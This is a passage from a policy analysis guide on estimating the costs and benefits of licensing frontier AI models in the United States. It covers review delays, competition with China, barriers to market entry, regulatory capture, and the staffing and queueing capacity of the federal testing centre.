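If one model is 60 days late and its successor arrives on time, the public loses $1.64 billion once. If every model is 60 days late, the public loses $16.4 billion a year. The cost is much larger if each review also delays the start of work on the next model, because the delays then accumulate.

Anthropic's recent releases show the difference. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, an average of about 77 days apart. If every developer worked at that pace and each review added 60 days to the cycle, progress would slow to about 56 percent of its former speed. If AI's value would otherwise grow by $100 billion a year, the public would be $220 billion a year worse off by the end of the fifth year.

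A deployment licence would probably not slow progress this much, because a developer can build its next model while it waits, though the developer would lose some revenue and user feedback. A training licence carries a greater risk, because the 60-day review in option E comes before each large run and the computers reserved for that run may sit idle.

### Can a review fit the development cycle?

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that prior approval is too slow for AI. He says developers often build models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. He expects delay, uncertainty and compliance costs to discourage experimentation.

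The aircraft comparison exaggerates the problem, because no AI proposal involves a five-year review. But even 90 days is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's recent releases. If each release had been delayed by 90 days, Fable 5 would have come out on 7 September, six days after the actual release of its successor. Fable 5.1 would have followed on 30 November and Fable 5.2 in February 2027. Users would usually have been about one version behind, which is a real loss, but innovation would have continued. The delay would be smaller if some of these updates were too minor to need a new licence.

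Supporters of a slower pace reply that AI is improving so fast that some delay is acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that "progress will still seem fast". His company, Anthropic, has voluntarily accepted some delay. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has postponed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. This suggests that a leading developer can survive a delay of weeks, but the delay may cost Anthropic much less than it costs its users.

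Other supporters of slowing down want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. People who think safety research needs time to catch up see slower progress as one of the benefits of a licence. An analyst can include that benefit, but only by explaining how the extra time would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

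### Postponed research and abandoned projects

Delayed medical uses could account for most of the cost. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI eventually prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a 60-day delay would result in about 4,900 additional deaths. At $10 million per death, that is a one-time loss of $49 billion, three times the yearly cost in the illustrative case.

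A new treatment still has to go through years of trials, and a shortage of patients or laboratories may hold it up more than the lack of a newer model. The agency could also give medical researchers early access to the model. The analyst should therefore count deaths from delayed treatment only where a later model would mean a later treatment. Delay had this direct an effect with the COVID-19 vaccines because the product was ready and people were waiting for it.

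Delay can also hold up safety work. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview, it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. A deployment licence would let a developer's own safety researchers keep using an unreleased model, but independent researchers would have to wait unless the licence included an exception for them.

Like drug companies and utilities, AI developers may also avoid ambitious projects that look hard to get approved. Unpredictable reviews probably discourage such projects more than short, regular reviews do. The government had still not published its framework for voluntary review by mid-October, as Conner notes, so developers outside the process had no public standard to plan for. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argues that any process for doing so should at least be stable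 and transparent. An analyst should therefore estimate the range of review times as well as the average.

### The lead over China

Castro also warns that foreign developers would keep releasing models while American ones waited. The United States would become less competitive in AI, and attackers could use the foreign models instead. Attackers' switch to foreign models is leakage, which already reduces the estimated benefit of a licence, so the analyst should not count it again as a cost.

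The damage a delay does to the American lead depends partly on the length of that lead. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and better protection against the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A constant delay of 60 days would use up 8 to 16 percent of that lead, but half of a four-month lead, the average gap Epoch AI measured in 2026 between the best closed and best open models.

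These percentages overstate the effect of a deployment licence, which only keeps a finished model from customers. The developer can still use the model to build the next one, and the government can test or use it too. The main effects would be lost foreign sales and slower adoption by American businesses. A training licence could reduce the technical lead directly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, starting from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This is a rough guess, and extra computing power cannot fully make up for a 60-day delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably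 require an agreement with China. On that view, a 60-day delay would do little for safety by itself.

Nobody has a reliable dollar value for the US lead in AI. If losing it would cost the United States $1 trillion and licensing raised the chance of losing it by 1 percentage point, the expected cost would be $10 billion. This number is no better supported than a guess at the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. An analyst who reports a break-even probability for catastrophe should also report one for losing the lead.

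### What defenders can do with the time

A delay also has benefits, even when the agency eventually approves the model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that companies that run critical infrastructure could find and fix flaws in their software. It released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

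Time could be worth even more if a developer testing an unreleased model discovered a weakness in widely used encryption. The developer could warn the government without revealing its method, and other organisations could switch to newer encryption standards before attackers had models that could find the weakness.

Anthropic held back Mythos even though no licence required it to, so the benefit of that delay belongs in the baseline. The analysis should credit a licence only for the days it adds, or for making less careful developers wait as well.

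Suppose attackers using a new model would do an extra $5 billion of damage in its first year, and repairs made during a 60-day wait would prevent a fifth of it. The wait would save $1 billion and cost $1.64 billion. The repairs would have to prevent about a third of the damage to cover the cost of the wait. If the damage were $50 billion, preventing 3.3 percent would be enough.

The first weeks of delay are probably the most valuable, because defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first. However, if a licence kept the model from everyone, defenders would have more time but would lack the tool that finds the flaws.

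### Shortening the wait

A statute can reduce the cost of delay in several ways, each of which makes some mistakes more likely.

| Feature | How it reduces the cost | Error it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Limits the length of the review | Wrongful approval of difficult cases near the deadline |
| Approval by default | Ends the wait if the agency is late | Wrongful approval of models that nobody has finished reviewing |
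| Provisional licence | Lets some users have the model during the review | Wrongful approval on a small scale; wrongful refusal if the limits stay in place too long |
| Lighter review of small updates | Shortens the wait for most releases | Wrongful approval of a major change that looks minor |

As drug approval showed, a deadline achieves little unless the agency must give a final answer by then. Approving applications by default when the deadline passes solves that problem, but it turns the licence into a power to block releases. Congress could limit default approval to updates of models the agency has already approved, so that an overworked agency would not approve a new and much more capable model by missing a deadline.

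The government has already used something like a provisional licence. About 20 approved organisations could use GPT-5.6 during its preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic. A minority of users gets much of the value from AI, so giving them early access could considerably reduce the cost of delay. If users with early access received 40 percent of the value during the wait, the cost of a 60-day delay would fall from $1.64 billion to about $1 billion. But each organisation with access is another place where the model could be stolen or misused.

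Lighter review of small updates reduces the cost of delay by less than it reduces the days of delay. Suppose that three large releases a year add $24 billion each and seven small ones add $4 billion each, for the same total of $100 billion. Cutting the wait for the small ones from 60 days to 10 removes 58 percent of the days of delay but only 23 percent of the cost, which falls from $16.4 billion to $12.6 billion. The shorter wait gives developers another reason to pass off large changes as small ones, as Boeing did with MCAS.

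## Justify a control on entry and estimate what it costs competition

Besides imposing the cost of delay, a licence can reduce the number of companies that compete, because an agency decides who may sell a frontier model. Circular A-4 has a special rule for regulations that do this.

### The presumption against controls on entry

The Circular sets a presumption against several kinds of economic regulation, including price controls and sales quotas in competitive markets. An agency that proposes such a regulation must meet a "particularly demanding burden of proof". The presumption also covers controls on entry into employment or production, except where they are "indispensable to protect health and safety". When the Biden administration was revising the Circular, Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, asked OMB to restore the presumption. The presumption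 is in force again because OMB went back to the 2003 text.

OMB's example of the exception is the FAA's tests for commercial pilots. Passengers cannot judge a pilot's skill before boarding, people on the ground did not choose the risk, and a lawsuit cannot undo a death. The tests measure the skills that prevent crashes, and the FAA does not cap the number of pilots who may pass. The victims of an AI catastrophe would be as unable to protect themselves as the passengers are, but AI tests predict disasters much less well than flying tests predict crashes.

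A deployment licence can act as a control on entry even though established companies also need approval for each new model. An established company can keep selling its old models while it waits, but a newcomer can sell nothing until its first model passes.

An agency could still adopt a licence that did not qualify for the exception, but it would have to meet the demanding burden of proof, which OMB did not quantify. One sensible way to meet it would be to show that the licence has a positive incremental net benefit even under unfavourable assumptions. If the licence did qualify, it would still have to pass the ordinary test of costs and benefits.

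OMB also warns that "regulations that increase market power for selected entities should be avoided". Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Licensing could give that power to the first few companies that qualify, even if it were necessary for safety.

### The argument a licensing rule would need

To use the exception, an agency would have to defend three claims:

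- The harm is to health and safety.
- Disclosure, liability and a power to block models would leave a substantial part of that harm.
- A licence would remove that part.

Some officials deny that the harm is serious. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, said that fears of AI hurting people were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A more difficult objection is that the best-documented danger is hacking, and much of the damage from hacking is financial. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as proof that serious risks have arrived, but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow". The best evidence is therefore for the danger with the weakest link to health. Attacks on hospitals or power grids can still kill people, so the agency should estimate deaths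 separately from financial losses and base its case for the exception on the deaths.

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks weaker measures can deal with the harm. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, notes that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests and held the model back without a government order. Companies want to protect their reputations, and lawsuits give them another reason to be careful and show which abilities cause real injuries. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also prefers product liability to an approval regime.

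One company's restraint is weak evidence of what its competitors will do. Hatheway, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge. Developers learn from lawsuits only after someone has been hurt, and no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail. If developers expected the government to rescue them, the threat of a lawsuit would deter them even less.

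These replies do not show that a blocking power would be inadequate, because it lets the government act before release. To show that, the agency would need evidence that many dangerous models would produce ambiguous test results or get past an overworked staff.

Lyons also doubts that a licence would remove the remaining harm. A drug's chemistry is fixed, but a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. He argues that if developers cannot stop their own models from hallucinating (stating falsehoods as facts), a government certificate would create a false sense of security. The comparison with hallucination is weak because the agency would test for a few specific dangers, and a failed test is useful even if a pass proves little. But he is right that a licence would miss a lot. In the earlier illustration, option C stops 30 percent of dangerous models, a licence stops 50 percent,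 and 40 percent of the blocked harm happens anyway. Option C therefore leaves 82 percent of the harm, and a licence would remove another 12 points, or about a seventh of the remainder.

### Can an agency show that a licence is indispensable?

OMB did not define "indispensable". On a strict reading, the agency must show that no weaker rule would protect the public adequately, which is hard when the country has barely tried any. The federal review is voluntary and dates only from the June 2026 order. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, would give the government compulsory access to frontier models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would neither require approval before release nor make developers fix problems found in testing.

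The agency could rule out some weaker options by reasoning alone. Telling customers about a danger does not protect other people, and liability is a weak deterrent for a developer that could never pay the damages. But whether a blocking power would be enough depends on how often tests are ambiguous and how often the agency acts too late, which only experience can show. Present evidence makes it plausible that a licence is needed instead of disclosure, but not that it is needed instead of option C.

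Waiting for experience is risky because that experience might include a catastrophe. For a danger that could kill millions, it would be reasonable to ask only whether weaker rules would probably leave a large, preventable risk. OIRA would have to choose between the two readings, and its choice could decide whether the presumption applies.

### Real costs and transfers

A licence can harm competition in several ways. The analyst has to separate real costs, which use up resources or destroy something people value, from transfers, which move money from one group to another.

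| Effect | Real cost | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | Staff time, tests and legal work, including the agency's own work | Fees that the developer pays the agency |
| Time without revenue | Idle staff and computers; benefits that users lose | Sales that move to an American rival |
| Uncertainty | Worthwhile projects that investors refuse to fund | Little |
| Higher prices | Purchases that customers give up | Extra money that the remaining customers pay |
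| Less variety | Needs that no available model meets well | Little |
| Capture of the agency | Lobbying, and bad decisions about safety | Extra profits for favoured companies |

The cost-of-delay formula already includes what users lose while they wait, so the analyst should not count that loss again here.

Price rises need the most care because most of the extra money customers pay may be a transfer to sellers rather than a net loss to society. Suppose Americans spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and weaker competition raises prices by 5 percent, which cuts purchases by 5 percent. The remaining customers pay an extra $4.75 billion, nearly all of it a transfer if the sellers' owners are American. In a textbook market, where the original price just covers the cost of one more sale, the net loss to society is half the price rise multiplied by the lost purchases, or $125 million.

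AI is not such a market, because a model costs much more to train than to run. If half the original price is profit over running costs, each lost purchase also eliminates that profit. The real loss is then $2.5 billion in profit plus $125 million, or about $2.6 billion. A small rise in prices can therefore cause a large loss even after the analyst excludes the transfer.

### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

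The studies of the 1962 drug law discussed above estimate its effect on the industry as a whole. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) estimates how the effects of American regulation differed between small and large companies, again using British trends to isolate them. Small companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines, and apparently benefited overall because they gained more in sales from reduced competition than they lost in research.

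Those extra sales were largely a transfer, so they do not count as a benefit of the law. They show why a large company might welcome a strict rule. Thomas's results share the weaknesses of the other studies of the 1962 law, so the size of the effect probably does not apply to AI, but the advantage to large companies might.

Small companies also seem to avoid being first into a new market. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device with the companies that followed it. The first spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer under review. Stern put the cost of that delay at 7 percent or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

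The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. The 2014 version of the study, Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used approvals from 1977 to 2007 and estimated a drop of about 40 percent for later entrants. It also found that the share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 percent lower among first entrants than among followers.

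Every company in Stern's comparison needed approval, so the study measures the cost of unclear rules, not the cost of requiring a licence. An AI agency could avoid part of that cost by publishing its tests and standards before the first application. The first developers to apply with a more capable model would probably be the largest. They would bear the burden of teaching the agency how to review it, which would benefit the smaller developers that applied later.

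Better evidence on removing a licence comes from medical devices that the FDA moved to a lighter category. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these with similar devices whose rules stayed the same. When the FDA replaced full approval, which usually requires clinical trials, with a simpler review, the number of companies entering rose tenfold and patent filings rose by 200 percent. When it dropped the simpler review for low-risk devices, new entry rose by 200 percent and the price of procedures that used them fell by 25 percent. Smaller companies and those with less experience of regulation increased their innovation most.

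Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. For the low-risk devices, reports of harm even fell, apparently because FDA clearance had protected manufacturers from lawsuits and removing it exposed them. The drop was largest among large companies, which cannot use bankruptcy to escape a judgment as easily as small ones can.

This is a strong argument against licensing familiar, low-risk products. It applies less to frontier AI, because the FDA chose devices with years of safety data, and Rogers thinks the case for testing before sale is strongest for risky new technologies. The liability result still suggests that Congress should not let an AI licence shield its holder from lawsuits.

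### Whom a frontier licence would keep out

Lyons expects a licence to protect companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. He also thinks it would make developers standardise their models, leaving them fewer ways to compete. Evidence from data protection law offers some support for the worry about small companies. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of the European Union's privacy law that found profits fell by 8 percent at companies heavily exposed to European markets. The effect was larger for small technology companies, while large IT providers had no significant decline.

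The cost of building a frontier system already keeps most companies out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts that cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American developers at five to ten. Rogers cites an average cost of $75 million for full approval of a medical device. If an AI licence cost as much, it would add 7.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model, but a company that spent $10 million modifying someone else's model would pay $85 million in total.

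The usual reply to Lyons is that a licence can exempt small companies. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, places its duties mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McGuireWoods expects relatively few companies to fall into that group (*The Great American AI Act*, 2026). In a post on X, Amodei argues that exemptions like this, and lighter tests for models behind the frontier, slow the leaders down and help their challengers.

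In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks answers that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That would be a serious flaw in a rule based on computation alone, but Anthropic's June framework covers only companies that also meet a threshold for revenue or research spending. Even so, WIRED notes that a handful of promising start-ups could soon meet such thresholds, because a competitive model now takes billions of dollars in capital. Those start-ups could probably afford a licence, but waiting for it might hurt them more than it would hurt a company with older models to sell.

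Exemptions also weaken the safety argument for licensing. Exempting small companies leaves much of the harm unprevented if they can build models as dangerous as those of the leaders. If they can't, the exemption is safe, but the exempt companies compete less with the best models. Supporters of licensing therefore cannot assume that a threshold will cover every dangerous model and still exempt every serious competitor.

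Licensing may burden developers that publish their weights more than it burdens other frontier companies. They would probably have to supply stronger evidence, and they may earn too little from an open model to pay for it. Companies that modify open models would then have fewer good ones to start from, even if they never needed a licence.

Companies just below the threshold have a reason to stay there. If crossing it would add $50 million in profit but $75 million in compliance costs, a company is better off not growing. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends a threshold that moves with the frontier, so that companies gain less by staying just below it. According to CSIS, the European Union has lower thresholds and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Designation catches dangerous models that a size test misses, but it makes small companies less sure that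 they are exempt.

The cost of lost entry is roughly the number of companies deterred, times their chance of success, times the value of a success. Suppose the licence deters one serious entrant every five years, each with a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and a success would bring real gains of $5 billion a year for ten years. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. Ten applications a year at $75 million each would add as much as $750 million a year in compliance costs, but the increase would be much smaller when measured against option C, which requires the same tests.

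*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) gives a reason to think the cost of lost entry is modest. Most of the economic gain from AI probably comes from using it widely, not from having more companies develop it. But the paper also predicts that users will receive most of that gain partly because developers compete on price, so the argument holds only if the licence leaves enough competitors.

### Capture by incumbents

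A captured regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help shape it, turning public fear into protection from competitors. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly and companies know far more about it than regulators do. Supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for thinking AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

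Lyons recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. A company's support for licensing is weak evidence of capture by itself, since the company can want a rule both because it improves safety and because it keeps rivals out. Even an unbiased agency may approve large companies faster because its reviewers already know their work.

A company's requests are more informative. Anthropic's October draft would have made it hard for the government to block anyone's model, which would have protected established developers more from the regulator than from competitors. Capture could therefore lead an agency to refuse sound models from newcomers or to approve dangerous ones from incumbents. If capture meant that a licence stopped 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 50 percent, the licence's extra benefit over option C would fall from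 $1.2 billion to $600 million a year.

Politicians can misuse a licence too. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, expects an AI licensing agency to punish companies the administration dislikes. Yet he considers the current informal review worse in some respects, because a licensing statute would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. On that view, a licence could reduce favouritism if Congress gave rejected applicants a quick way to appeal.

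## Test whether the agency could run the licence

The estimates so far mostly assume that the agency can review every frontier model properly and on time. An agency with too few experts might rush its reviews and approve a larger number of harmful models, reject models it does not understand, or leave applications waiting. The agency's capacity therefore affects both the benefits and the costs of a licence, and the analyst should account for it when estimating each.

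Suppose a licence stops only 35 percent of dangerous models, instead of 50 percent, because reviews are rushed. On the earlier illustrative figures, its benefit falls from $3 billion a year to $2.1 billion. If mandatory testing with blocking power (option C) still stops 30 percent, the licence's advantage over it falls by three-quarters, from $1.2 billion to $300 million. But an understaffed office would probably run option C badly too, so the analyst should assume that the same agency runs both.

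*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) examines whether government could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that all four share the same practical problems. Government has to decide which part of it enforces the rules, keep their scope from growing too broad, and choose standards although experts disagree about how to measure trustworthy AI. Since option C also needs standards, these problems are only a partial argument against going further. They are more serious for licensing, because an agency with no agreed standard can still collect disclosures but would have to either guess whether a model qualifies for a licence or refuse to grant one.

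### What each application requires

A deployment licence (option D) would involve roughly the following work.

| Task | Staff | Computing power | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Test designers, weapons and hacking experts, lawyers | Little | Results from earlier models | Classified knowledge of attackers |
| Run or check tests | Engineers, red-teamers, biologists | Most of the total | The model with and without its safeguards | Secure computers for weapons tests |
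| Judge the developer's safety case | Senior AI researchers | Little | Training records and internal test results | Trade secrets |
| Decide | Officials and lawyers | None | The whole file | Public reasons that reveal no dangerous details |
| Monitor | Incident investigators, engineers | Some, to retest updates | Incident reports and usage records | Users' privacy |
| Revoke | Investigators and trial lawyers | Little | Evidence of the new danger | Sealed evidence in court |

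Testing a frontier model is slow, skilled work. Evaluators have to try different tools and instructions to bring out the model's full abilities, according to IFP, a think tank. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or the test was faulty.

The agency can probably obtain computing power more easily than expert staff. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, expects the main constraints to be experts, who are scarce and better paid in industry, and secure facilities for classified work. Reviewers also need clearances and agreements with other agencies before they can use the government's classified knowledge of weapons and attackers.

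Early applications would probably take the most work, and the agency would have the fewest experts to review them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, because regulators know too little to write detailed rules, and adding specific rules later. It acknowledges that principles cost more to enforce, so the agency would need the most expert judgement in this early period.

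### What exists today

The obvious candidate to run the licence is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no power to issue licences. Its mandate covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

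Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at about eight times that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the $15 million figure and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

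The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, had the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all its AI work in 2026, so CAISI has fewer. None of CAISI's six teams was hiring in late September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*.

CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its published work this year includes assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*). But Transformer points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Secrecy could explain part of that difference.

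CAISI's independence is in more doubt than its skill. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, the next one resigned within months, and NIST's head is now filling in. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. ABC News reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this arrangement will bring the agency more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. A licensing agency that depended so closely on the president's staff would struggle to persuade a court or a rejected developer that it had judged a model on the evidence.

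CAISI may get more money, but not enough to run a licence. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for CAISI, including funding for 34 new posts. NIST forecasts that this would pay for eight published evaluations in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four or five a year without the increase. A House bill would raise the budget only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped its supporters from seeking more.

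IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its present duties and $84 million to do them all. Under IFP's assumptions, the larger sum would pay for about 185 people and only about $6 million of computing. Sexton wants at least $100 million. CAISI's present duties include doing research and tracking foreign AI, but not deciding licence applications or defending refusals in court.

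The older regulators are far larger. Their figures below are approximate and date from the mid-2020s.

| Agency | Yearly budget | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–15 million | Fewer than 82 | Voluntary AI testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80–90 million | More than three times CAISI's | AI testing and research |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Just under $1 billion | 2,800 | 94 power reactors and other nuclear users |
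| FDA, human drugs | Over $2 billion | 5,000 | About 50 new drugs a year, plus generics and drugs on sale |
| FAA, aviation safety | $1.8 billion | 7,500 | Aircraft, airlines, pilots and repair shops |

An AI agency would not need to be that big, because it might receive only ten applications a year from a handful of developers. A budget of $100 million would allow $10 million per application. For comparison, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug in fiscal year 2026, though that fee does not cover all its costs.

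### Why spare capacity is worth paying for

An agency that can complete 12 reviews a year might seem well equipped for ten applications. It would in fact take about six months to deal with each one. If applications arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and the office handles one at a time, queueing theory gives

average time in years = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per year − applications per year).

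This includes both the wait and the review itself.

| Reviews possible per year | Average time | Reviews that take over 90 days | Average time with 11 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 183 days | 61% | 365 days |
| 15 | 73 days | 29% | 91 days |
| 20 | 36.5 days | 8% | 41 days |

The queue builds up because the office cannot save its idle days for busy periods. With capacity for 12 applications a year, reviewers have nothing to do for a sixth of the time, but they need months to catch up whenever three applications arrive together. One extra application a year doubles the average time.

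The formula is only a rough guide. If every review took equally long, the averages would fall to 106 days with capacity for 12 and 27 days with capacity for 20. But developers tend to release models in bunches to match their rivals, which lengthens queues. Adding people may also not shorten each review. If four teams with the same total capacity each handled one application at a time, the averages would be about 242 and 79 days.

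Raising capacity from 12 to 20 reviews a year saves an average of 146 days per model. If each extra review costs $10 million, the eight extra reviews cost $80 million a year. At the earlier illustrative value of $10 billion a year per model, the time saved is worth $4 billion per release. At only $100 million a year per model, ten releases would still save $400 million. Spare review capacity would be one of the cheapest ways to reduce the cost of a licence, though an office that is idle half the time may look wasteful at a budget hearing.

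Under option C, spare capacity affects safety rather than speed. Even with room for 20 reviews, 44 percent would take longer than the 30-day limit if the agency finished each one in turn. Khan finds the same weakness in a plan OpenAI published in June that would require CAISI to test frontier models. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses its deadline, instead of automatically allowing the model's release.

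### Adding capacity and what could go wrong

Fees could fund the agency, as they fund much of drug and reactor review. A $10 million application fee would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model. But an agency that depends on fees may try to please the companies that pay them. An annual charge based on AI revenue would be safer than a fee per application because the agency's income would not depend on how many models it reviewed. Newcomers would also pay less.

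An agency also needs time to hire staff once it has the money. NIST budgeted for its 34 new posts to provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time workers in the first year. Most of the scientists would earn $144,000 or $169,000, and leading AI companies pay several times that. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) also blames recruiting problems on slow hiring and on rules that make recruits sell their investments, and it calls for a special hiring authority for AI experts.

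Private evaluators could pay higher salaries and hire faster than the agency, but they would be less independent if developers chose and paid them. Suppose three evaluators would catch 60, 50 and 30 percent of dangerous models. If the agency assigned them at random, they would catch an average of 47 percent. If every developer picked the most lenient, that evaluator would catch 30 percent, and the licence would stop no more dangerous models than option C does in the earlier example. The agency should choose the evaluator and pay it from a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

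Khan questions whether the country needs private evaluators. Few qualified ones exist, and governments usually turn to them when officials have too many assessments to handle, which would hardly happen with about five frontier developers. Government reviewers could also use classified information more easily. There might be too few of them if the licence covered every update, so a mix of government and private evaluators could make sense later.

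Letting outsiders help build tests is safer, because the agency can check a test before adopting it. In October the data company Scale published a benchmark for chemical risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The agency should still watch for conflicts of interest, since Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

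Delegating tests to the developer's own staff would save the agency the most work, but delegation can fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Random checks would help. If the agency secretly repeated a fifth of the tests, a developer that falsified five results would escape detection about one time in three. The agency should still run the weapons tests itself.

ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI already borrows people through guest research posts and work with nonprofits. IFP regards staff on loan from other agencies as a stopgap that could not sustain even the minimal version of CAISI. Experts from AI companies would know the most, but many would expect to return to the industry. They should have to wait before doing so, and they should not review their former employer's models.

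AI tools could bring the largest gains if they work. If they cut the length of each review by a third, an agency with capacity for 12 reviews could complete 18, and the average time would fall from 183 days to 46. The tools are suited to reading test records, though people would still have to make the final decision. But a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model under review, especially if the same company built both. Nobody should count the extra capacity until trials show that the tools catch dangers planted by experts.

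### Two estimates of capacity

An analyst should report one set of results for a fully funded agency and another for the agency likely to exist. The second set should assume only the money that Congress has appropriated or will probably appropriate, and only the posts the agency can fill, even if the statute provides for more. The figures in the example inputs below are illustrative, except for the current budget proposals.

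| | Fully funded agency | Agency likely to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $100 million or more | $20–27 million |
| Reviews possible per year | 20 | 12 |
| Average time per application | 36.5 days | 183 days |
| Dangerous models stopped | 50% | 35% |
| Sound models refused | 10% | 15% |

Twelve reviews may be too high an estimate for the smaller agency. NIST forecasts eight published evaluations for 2027, and a licence review would take more work than most of those. If the agency received ten applications and completed eight reviews a year, its backlog would grow by two applications every year.

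If the analyst also wants a single figure, they should average the results for the two agencies, weighted by how likely each agency is. Averaging the agencies' capacities instead would understate the delay. An agency with capacity for 16 reviews takes 61 days on average, but the expected time is 110 days if capacity is equally likely to be 12 or 20.

Congress could also delay the licence until the agency had enough reviewers, as OpenAI's plan would do for mandatory testing. The analyst would then count the licence's costs and benefits only from when it took effect, but would have to include the cost of building the agency and the risk from models released during the delay.

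## Compare the options step by step, with numbers

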